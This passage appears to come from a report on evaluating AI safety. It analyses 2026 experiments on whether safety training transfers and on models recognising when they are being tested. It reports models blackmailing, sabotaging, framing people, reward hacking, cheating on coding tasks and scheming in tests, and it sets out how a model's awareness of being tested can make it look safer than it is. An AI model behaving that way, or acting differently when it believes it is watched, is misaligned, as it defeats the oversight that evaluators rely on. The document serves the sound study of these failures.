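The evaluator then registers its plan, publishes one hash for each team's file, and draws lots to decide how to use each team's work. The draw can use a lottery result from a date named in the plan, since neither the evaluator nor the developer can influence it. The draw assigns whole teams because a writer's habits appear in all of that writer's families. If part of a team's work were open and part sealed, developers could learn those habits from the open part.

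| Use | Who sees the requests | Who may query them | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: 3 families | Everyone | Anyone, without limit | Scores by family, labelled as development results |
| Validation: 3 families | Their authors and the evaluator | The developer, through the evaluator, for up to ten versions | To the developer, only whether a version beat the best so far; at the end, the number of queries and the final score |
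| Sealed: 3 families | Their authors and an outside custodian until the final test | The evaluator, once, on the version named for release | Scores by family, for harmful and harmless requests separately |
| Reserve: 3 families | Their authors and the custodian | Nobody until a retest | Only the hash until then |

The custodian, which could be a university department or a law firm, holds the sealed and reserve files. It hands over the sealed file only after the developer has named the version it intends to release. The developer may train on the open families and use the validation families for some guidance on whether its changes carry over to disguises it can't see. The validation score doesn't count as held-out evidence because the developer can use it to guide those changes.

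Suppose each of the three sealed families has 100 harmful requests, and the model responds safely to 97, 94 and 71 of them. The average is 87.3%, but the evaluator should report the 71% first. The formula for a test used once gives each score a margin of 15.5 points, with 95% confidence that all three true rates fall within their margins, provided the requests within a family are reasonably independent. The true rate for the weakest family is then at most 86.5%, so the developer can't claim 90% for every disguise tested.

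The developer should learn what went wrong, so the evaluator hands over the family the model failed. That family then counts as open, and a retest uses the reserve families. The retest report also includes the first result, so that the developer doesn't publish only the better of two attempts. After a second failure, no sealed families are left, and a third attempt has to wait until someone writes new ones.

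If the evaluator sent the requests through the developer's ordinary servers, it should not reuse any of the three sealed families after that run, even if the model passed. It could reuse them on another company's model if the test ran in a sealed computing environment. In either case, the plan sets a retirement date, perhaps 18 months after the draw, when the evaluator publishes every remaining file, including any unused reserve families, and the random strings that let readers check the hashes.

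## Experiments on whether safety training in language models transfers

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published three experiments on whether a language model that learns to behave safely in one kind of situation also does so in others. Each compared how models that differed in one part of their training behaved in situations unlike that training.

It helps to ask how far each test is from the training data, meaning how few features the two share. These features include the subject, the format, who has to make the decision and who wrote the examples. This distance has no unit, but researchers can often rank several tests from nearest to farthest.

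### Test-like scenarios and advice to users

After finding blackmail in its 2025 tests of AI agents, Anthropic tried several kinds of training to prevent it (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The main measure was the average of three scenario tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action in 22% of cases.

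The researchers first tried training on scenarios similar to those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well and trained Sonnet 4 on these. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every example showed good behaviour in a situation very like the test.

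Next they improved the responses by adding a passage to the model's instructions, for instance telling it to act openly and oppose deception. They removed the passage before training on the responses. With the passage, the model was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas before it had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new responses cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of such responses cut it to about 1%.

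The researchers also built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval.

| Training data | Who faces the dilemma | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 22% |
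| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | The model | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | The model | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, enlarged | The model | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | The user | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good in the table, apart from their size, but they had different effects on results in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve those results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of the assessment. The scenario tests alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

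Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, and Sonnet 4.5 came close to one. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison, but it shows that models with almost the same blackmail score can behave very differently in other situations.

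### Distance or better responses

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one step of the process at a time, suggest that how well training data works depends on more than how much it differs from the test.

To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of Claude's constitution in view. The constitution is Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The misalignment rate was 2% when Claude didn't revise the questions, which is within the margin of error of the full process, and 19% when it didn't rewrite the answers.

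On the scenario tests, the quality of the answers in the training data mattered much more than whether the data used advice or test-like scenarios. With unimproved answers, the advice data had almost no effect and did slightly worse than the test-like scenarios (19% against 15%). After Claude improved the answers, both kinds of data brought the rate close to zero.

Distance may still explain the difference on the automated assessment. The two datasets also differ in format, in the range of subjects and in how Claude improved the answers, so the comparison can't show whether it does. A cleaner experiment would apply the same constitutional rewriting to the test-like scenarios, cut both datasets to 3 million tokens and compare the two models on the assessment.

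Kutasov and colleagues also tried training data that was even less like the tests. They used documents discussing the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none written specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is a substantial effect for material so different from the tests, but the remaining rate was still far higher than the rate for all three misaligned actions together after training on the advice dataset. This comparison is only rough because the starting models and the tests differed.

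In another experiment, the researchers kept the harmful user requests from ordinary safety training but added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. Although the tools were never needed, scores on the scenario tests improved slightly faster, which suggests that the narrow format of the earlier training was part of the original problem. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, whereas the blackmail tests put the model in charge of an email account.

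### How the scenario tests became validation data

Contamination is less of a concern in this experiment than in most. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included those scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues kept the blackmail test out of the training data for the advice experiment, and they describe it as held out. But they also say that working through many dataset variants was one of the most important parts of the project, and they judged those variants by the scenario tests, so the tests had become a validation set.

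Their appendix lists eight passages for improving responses, plus a control with none. The 3% is the result for the passage that did best on the tests. Luck is unlikely to explain much of the fall from 15% to 3%, or from 22% to 1%. The more serious concern is that the researchers may have found the data that best prevents blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, when other data might have been better at preventing misbehaviour in general.

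The automated assessment provides some evidence of transfer, because it covers other failures and the model trained on the advice dataset did well on it. But the team also tracked this assessment, and the published account does not report which dataset decisions it influenced. Although the advice dataset's format is very different from the tests, the people and the model that designed the data knew what the tests were about. Production began with a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests, and Claude used this summary to choose relevant principles from the constitution.

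Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how developers can accidentally optimise measurements they meant to hold out. It adds that training on honeypots, scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, could make a model better at recognising tests, which would be another possible explanation for low scores.

The evidence would have been stronger if the team had chosen datasets using only the blackmail and sabotage scenarios and run the false-accusation scenario once, on the final model. Even then, the test would have covered only one family of scenarios. Lynch and colleagues later tested Claude models in quite different scenarios and found further failures.

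### Holding out a whole domain

OpenAI's June experiment used rewards instead of written example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write realistic conversations that each combined one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction, and the domains include health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

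Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models with the same amount of compute. The baseline received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data, and the other model received the same mixture with 5% of it replaced by the new conversations. On conversations not used in training, covering seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the other model scored 0.607. They call this test set held out, but all seven traits were in the training data, so it measures learning more than transfer.

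The evidence of transfer comes from 53 other evaluations, on topics such as deception, cheating on programming tasks and medical safety. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Thirty improvements and three declines were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among significant results. Without a correction, about three of 53 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

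The uncertainty estimates for these figures account for variation between test samples but not between training runs. A second run with a different random seed might change which evaluations improve.

The training data and the evaluations also overlap in subject. The 12 training domains include AI research and alignment, where conversations deal with oversight and the failures of AI systems, and so do some of the 53 evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which they held out a whole domain, much as Fomin left out whole datasets of malicious prompts.

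In one experiment, the replacement data contained only health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

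The other experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction by removing all health and science conversations from the replacement data. The model still improved across 10 evaluations of health and mental health, some graded by criteria that doctors wrote. The standard 95% of the data was the same for both models, so extra practice on medical questions can't explain the gain.

Overlap in subject matter therefore cannot account for all of the improvement. But the experiments hold out only the domain, so the training and test data can still involve the same trait. In one training example, a user wants to cite a medical trial that the model mentioned earlier, and the right answer admits that the model can't verify the trial exists. Rewarding this answer trains honesty, which a test of deception in programming also requires. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that such common features may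 explain the results, and consider this part of their hypothesis that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few broad traits. They could test the hypothesis further by removing every trait related to honesty from the training data and measuring deception again.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support from a university laboratory in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained a small Mistral model on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They filtered out harassment examples that also involved weapons, and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation. The models still became safer in the categories the filter had removed.

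The experiment also compared four sets of principles for writing the training answers, each based on a different ethical theory. The set that produced the safest model after training on all categories did not always transfer best after training on only one. A developer who wants safety training to transfer therefore has to measure transfer when choosing a method, rather than rely on scores for familiar categories.

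### Refusals and the choice of reward

Two controls help explain the June results. In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The effect came from what OpenAI rewarded, not simply from training on more conversations about difficult situations.

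As the other control, the researchers checked whether the model had merely learned to refuse. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average.

That average hides an important difference. Seven of the 20 evaluations measure the traits used in training, and the average gain on those was about 20 points. On the other 13 it was about six, and on several tests of serious misconduct it almost disappeared:

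| Evaluation | Baseline score, no refusals | Trained model, no refusals | Rise in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 | 6.2 points |
| Scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 | 10.1 points |
| Deceptive use of tools | 0.050 | 0.122 | 16.1 points |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 | −1.7 points |

Refusal can be the right response in a test of scheming, so extra refusals aren't necessarily a defect. But they mean the scheming result could come from a model that refuses more often and otherwise behaves as before, whereas the programming result shows a model behaving better while it does the task. Excluding refused questions leaves a selected, perhaps easier, set, so the table can't show exactly how much of each gain refusals explain.

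The gains also shrink as the tests become less like the training. The gain was 20.1 points on new conversations about the trained traits and averaged 9.1 points across the 53 independent evaluations. Sixteen of these use prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products. Scores improved on 14 of the 16, and the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real prompts are the closest to the situations a safety claim covers, so the 3.6-point figure is more useful for predicting the benefit to users. But the gains are hard to compare because the evaluations have different scales and starting points, and a model that already does well on one has less room to improve.

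### How many tests are 53 evaluations?

An improvement on 44 of 53 evaluations is less impressive if many of them measure the same thing. To check for this kind of overlap, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. They calculated the rank correlation between each pair of evaluations, where 1 means that both rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.107. When they randomly shuffled the scores, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials.

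They also looked for the single underlying factor that explained the most variation. It explained 28.2%, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. When they used such a factor to predict how models would rank on an evaluation left out of the calculation, the average correlation was 0.288. It fell to 0.165 after they removed the part of each score that general ability could explain.

They take this as evidence that different kinds of aligned behaviour have something in common, and the results support that, but the common part is small. With a correlation of 0.107, a model's rank on one evaluation only weakly predicts its rank on another, even when both appear to measure the same problem. EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks both test for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended, but their scores were not strongly correlated.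 A good honesty score is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a model commits sabotage.

Even weak correlations reduce the amount of independent evidence a good deal when there are many tests. If n results have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 53 evaluations and ρ = 0.107, this comes to about eight. The calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that the effects of training are correlated in the same way as the scores of OpenAI's models. It does show why the number of evaluations is a poor measure of how thoroughly a laboratory has tested transfer.

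### Measuring at several distances

OpenAI's March experiment had a mostly negative result, but its design is the most informative of the three about where transfer stops. It studied midtraining, in which developers continue training a model on ordinary-looking documents before turning it into an assistant. They hope that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs will make it behave like them.

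Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported a large transfer effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, they generated about 2,800 documents per question in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. A small model whose pretraining data included the documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 45% for a model pretrained without them. On the textbook questions, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

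The effect was almost as large on questions without matching documents. This suggests strong transfer to new situations, but only within one environment family, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. The textbook questions hold out the particular situations but keep nearly everything else the same.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added tests that were less similar to the training material. The researchers made three versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

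| Test | What it has in common with the documents | Effect of good documents compared with bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Article questions | The same situations and a choice between actions | Clear improvement |
| Textbook questions | Similar dangers and a choice between actions | Smaller improvement |
| Seven chat tests | Some of the same dangers, in open answers | Similar scores on five, opposite effects on the other two |
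| Agentic tests | Some of the same dangers, in tasks with several steps | No significant difference on average |

OpenAI needed both the near test (multiple-choice questions) and the far tests (agentic ones) to show that the training worked but that its effect was limited. The multiple-choice questions alone would have confirmed the earlier success. With only the agentic tests, nobody could have told whether the documents had no effect on the model or had an effect that did not carry over. The same problem arose with a driving system that ran red lights in its own training town.

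The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was just as valuable for comparison. On every chat test, the models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high as the model trained on neither. Testing only the documents about well-behaved AIs against no documents would have suggested that stories about good AIs make chat models safer, without showing that stories about bad AIs have much the same benefit. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI safety makes the subject more prominent for the model, however the AIs in them behave.

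One of the chat tests also shows how quickly a distant test can become a near one. It has prompts in 12 domains and grading criteria about long-term outcomes and respect for human agency. It closely resembles the training conversations that OpenAI described three months later. If OpenAI produced both in a similar way, the test could count as distant for the March experiment but not for the June one.

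### Rules described but never demonstrated

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, helps to explain why the effect of midtraining fades. It uses an invented trading company whose AI dispatcher must choose a ship for each voyage. In one version, the documents describe dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules. Because the company and its rules are fictional, the models could not have learned them from the web, so the study controls contamination much better than most tests of language models do.

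After midtraining, Baines and colleagues trained the models on examples that demonstrated five of the rules and tested them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. Training on documents about a rule therefore helped, but demonstrations helped far more. The gain from the documents shrank when the researchers removed examples of the two rules and left only descriptions.

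They also built an exact counterpart to the CoinRun problem. In these training examples, following the charter and choosing the cheapest ship always led to the same decision, so the examples gave no evidence of which motive was right. The charter documents led GLM-4.5-Air to follow the charter in 90% of the test cases where the two motives conflicted. When they replaced 2% of the training examples (164 out of 8,192) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

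Both versions of the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a chat test would have missed the 77-point difference in their actions. This is a strong reason to include tests in which the model acts, particularly when training consists mainly of reading. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match what leading companies do in private, and their pipeline had much less post-training than a commercial model receives.

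### Holding out the grader

A model can also learn what its grader rewards. If a grader gives long explanations higher scores, a model trained on those scores may write longer ones without becoming any safer. The same grader will then record an improvement even on tasks the model has never seen, so holding out tasks does not prevent this error.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, held out both. The study uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an AI agent works with simulated tools and receives separate scores for safety and helpfulness. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the record, but afterwards it asked the user for the amount.

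Plaut trained each model on 72 tasks and tested it on the other 72, using three different splits. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, graded the training examples separately. Every model trained on GPT-5 mini's grades was tested with Qwen as the grader, and vice versa. An improvement specific to one grader's grading should therefore have shrunk or disappeared in the test.

The main question was whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. Let S be the safety score after safety training alone, H the score after helpfulness training alone, and SH the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Plaut defines persistence as

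(SH − H) / (S − H).

The measure is 1 if the later training does not reduce safety and 0 if it removes the whole benefit of the safety training. It averaged 0.84 over four models. This is encouraging, but Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. Safer models were consistently less helpful.

Testing a model with a different grader from the one used in training removes only part of the problem. Both graders received the same instructions and the same list of possible risks for each task. If a list omits a danger, both will overlook it, and a model that has learned to avoid only the listed dangers will score well with both. A stricter test would also change the instructions, or have people grade a sample without seeing the list. Publishing both graders' scores for the same answers would help too, because the difference would measure how far a model had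 adapted to the grader it trained with.

Separate graders are becoming more important as models take over more of the training process. In *SIGMA* (2026), one model uses a written specification of good behaviour and a list of domains to write the training tasks, the grading criteria and the rewards. If it misinterprets part of the specification, all three can contain the same mistake. Anthropic's advice dataset has a milder form of the problem, since Claude wrote and rewrote the answers. A Claude model that grades the result may give higher scores to answers in its own style, as Bansal and Maini's simulation suggests.

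### Why the results differ

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have reached opposite conclusions about training on documents. Anthropic reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, while OpenAI found almost no lasting benefit. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic used a little over 300 million tokens and OpenAI used about 340 million.

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail scenario, one of the two chat tests on which good and bad documents had different effects. On that test, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs behaved better. If OpenAI had reported only the blackmail test, the two companies' results would seem to agree.

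The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's mostly described an AI facing a particular choice, while many of Anthropic's discussed the principles in Claude's constitution or showed how a character reasoned about a problem. The ablation of the advice dataset gives some reason to think explanations matter, because the answers had little effect until Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution. But that experiment used conversations rather than documents, and nobody has tested both companies' documents on the same model.

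The training that follows the documents may matter as much. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Anthropic followed the documents with conversations that included some safety data and, in one experiment, with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefit persisted through the reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining works best when later examples agree with it and that a few conflicting examples can undo it. Documents may therefore be able to strengthen safety training but not replace it.

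OpenAI's June experiment is less comparable with the other two. It rewarded good behaviour directly, over a wide range of situations, and the control with a different reward shows that rewarding good behaviour was essential. Of the three, it gives the best evidence that safety training can carry over to another subject. It gives less evidence about whether the training carries over to new kinds of misconduct, because the trained traits were broad enough to cover most of what the evaluations measured.

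In all three cases, the company that trained the models also chose the evaluations, ran them and published the scores. OpenAI reduced this problem by including public benchmarks that outsiders wrote, and by publishing a negative result in March. Outsiders still can't check which evaluations the company considered and left out, or how many training runs came before the published ones. The studies by Baines, Del Pinal, Plaut and their colleagues don't have this conflict of interest, but they used smaller or less capable models and different training methods.

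An outside evaluator could find out whether training on advice transfers better than training on test-like scenarios, without training any new models. Anthropic already has one version of Sonnet 4 trained on 3 million tokens of advice and another trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the two score almost the same on Anthropic's own tests. The evaluator could run both, along with the original Sonnet 4, on sealed scenarios that played no part in choosing either dataset. A grader from another company could score the answers without knowing which model produced them.

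## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Sealing a scenario keeps it out of the training data, but a model may still recognise it as a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It could make the fifth premise of a held-out shift test false, namely that the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

A model can recognise a test even if the test was not in its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test for political flattery in which an automated auditor played a user who dropped an opinion as soon as the model questioned it. After the third reversal, the model replied that people don't change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it. The auditor had made up the conversation as it went along, so the training data could not have contained a copy. A model can also have memorised the fix for a programming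 task and still treat the task as ordinary work. New scenarios solve the problem of memorised answers, but a model can recognise them as tests just as easily as old ones.

### How far failure rates can differ

How far a model's failure rate in use can differ from its rate in a test depends on the total variation distance, d, between the test inputs and the real ones. An input here is everything the model receives, including its instructions, tools and earlier conversation. For any group of inputs, a tester could compare the share of test inputs that fall in the group with the share of real inputs that do, and d is the largest such difference. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The bound is

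|failure rate in use − failure rate in the test| ≤ d.

To see why, imagine pairing all but a fraction d of the test inputs with identical real inputs. Because the inputs in a pair are identical, the model is equally likely to fail on both, so only the unpaired inputs can make the failure rates differ. The difference is largest if the model fails on every unpaired real input and on no unpaired test input. The bound assumes that the same behaviour counts as a failure in both settings. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) derives a related bound from how much information the inputs carry about the setting.

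Nobody can calculate d directly for anything as varied as conversations, but a classifier provides a lower limit. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of test and real inputs and labels 60% of them correctly. Its accuracy is ½ + ½(t − r), where t is the share of test inputs it labels as tests and r is the share of real inputs it labels as tests, so t − r is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.2. Since t − r cannot exceed d, d must be at least 0.2.

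If the model fails on 0.4% of the test inputs, the bound therefore allows a failure rate of up to 20.4% in use, or more if d is above 0.2. Suppose 20% of real inputs are of a kind missing from the test and the rest look exactly like test inputs. The best classifier would label the missing kind as real and everything else as a test, and would be right 60% of the time. A model that failed on all inputs of the missing kind and on 0.4% of the others would fail 20.3% of the time in use.

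The same 60% classifier accuracy can also occur when there is very little risk. Suppose instead that test and real inputs differ only in one weak cue, such as a tidy layout, which appears in 60% of test inputs and 40% of real ones. At worst, all the failures are on untidy inputs, which make up 40% of the test and 60% of real use. A failure rate of 0.4% in the test then means a failure rate of at most 0.6% in real use. To tell which of the two cases applies, a tester has to know which cues separate the inputs, as well as how accurately a classifier can separate them.

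Low classifier accuracy would not show that d is small, because a better classifier might find cues the first one missed. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over a fixed set. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, have the same limitation. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a small model agreed with a false claim only when the prompt gave it a flat-Earther's persona. After further training, a probe could identify the persona in the prompt no better than chance. The model still agreed with the false claim until the training pressure was much higher, so information about the persona was still affecting its answers.

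### What researchers measured in 2026

Li and colleagues tested how well 12 models could tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three companies did best. An AUROC of A is possible only if d is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), so the lowest score implies that d was at least about 0.31, and the highest that it was at least about 0.53. Part of the difference between the two sets of transcripts is the kind of task, since the evaluations contained a larger share of chats and the real transcripts a larger share of coding sessions.

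Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026). They asked GPT-5.2 to classify finished transcripts of its own work, searched its written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

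| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column implies that d is at least 0.94 between real use and each of the three kinds of test, so the bound excludes almost nothing. The classifier relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. A held-out shift test deliberately uses unusual conditions, so the relevant d is between the test inputs and real inputs in the same condition, rather than ordinary use. For example, a tester's ROT13 requests should be compared with real users' ROT13 requests.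 If real users rarely send such requests, there may be too few to measure this d.

In the reward-hacking row, GPT-5.2 classified every transcript as a test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.20% of them. Counting voiced suspicion can therefore greatly understate a model's ability to recognise tests. However, a model with this ability may not consider, while working, whether it is being tested.

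Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show evaluation awareness rising. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. The score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

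Internal evidence of this kind can be ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open-weight models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and do not generalize to free-form prompts. A probe may therefore detect multiple-choice formatting rather than a model's belief that it is being tested. This ambiguity affects the explanation of the behaviour but not the bound, because a model that behaves better on anything formatted like an exam will also look safer in the test than in use.

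### Did test-like training raise awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5?

Anthropic suspects that training Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in its tests made the model more likely to say it was being tested, but the company's documents do not establish this. The model did voice this suspicion more often as training went on. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly, Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier ones at recognising evaluations. Training therefore seems to have made the model more inclined to consider that it might be in a test, without making it better at detecting one.

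Anthropic's study of the model's internals fits this explanation. On prompts very similar to the training scenarios, the internal feature that grew most during the later stages of training represented fake or suspicious content. But Anthropic wrote that it lacked a "complete picture" of the cause. It expected the cause to be connected to its harmlessness training, which had expanded to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests.

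According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed training material that it suspected of increasing the model's awareness of being tested, including every scenario that resembled a honeypot. An early version voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic hypothesises that other training, which taught the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, also encouraged it to consider testing as a motive.

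A model can therefore voice suspicion at a high rate without being trained on test-like scenarios, though the scenarios may still have contributed to Sonnet 4.5's rate. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one with the scenarios and one without, and measure awareness in both.

### Tests made from real conversations

A production evaluation avoids artificial scenarios by starting from real use. In OpenAI's version, called deployment simulation, researchers take conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and automated graders check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to see whether the predicted rates of misbehaviour were right.

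GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests at similar rates, 5.12% and 5.38% respectively. Taken alone, these figures show only that d is at least 0.0026. It could be larger, because the classifier's task was not to separate simulated conversations from real ones.

The forecasts are better evidence. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's predictions of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and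 the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Old conversations cannot show what users will do with tools the previous model lacked.

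Deployment simulation does well on the fifth premise because it makes the test resemble ordinary use. That resemblance also causes its main limitation as a held-out shift test, since past conversations mostly involve familiar conditions and provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. A tester could search the records for unusual conversations, if the company grants access and users have already produced some.

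### Realism checks in automated audits

When no suitable conversations exist, testers can try to make invented scenarios more convincing. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the tested model and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. It also revised the seeds, for example by adding background so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the two changes reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone.

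Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, from cues in the task itself, such as conflicting goals or unusual authority. An auditor can remove the environmental cues, but the task cues are often what the scenario is designed to test, so a realistic version may still look suspicious.

Making scenarios more realistic can also make them weaker tests. Several models took fewer unrequested actions after the changes, probably because the opportunities to misbehave came later and were less obvious, and some models missed them. A tester who saw only the lower rate might conclude that the models had become safer.

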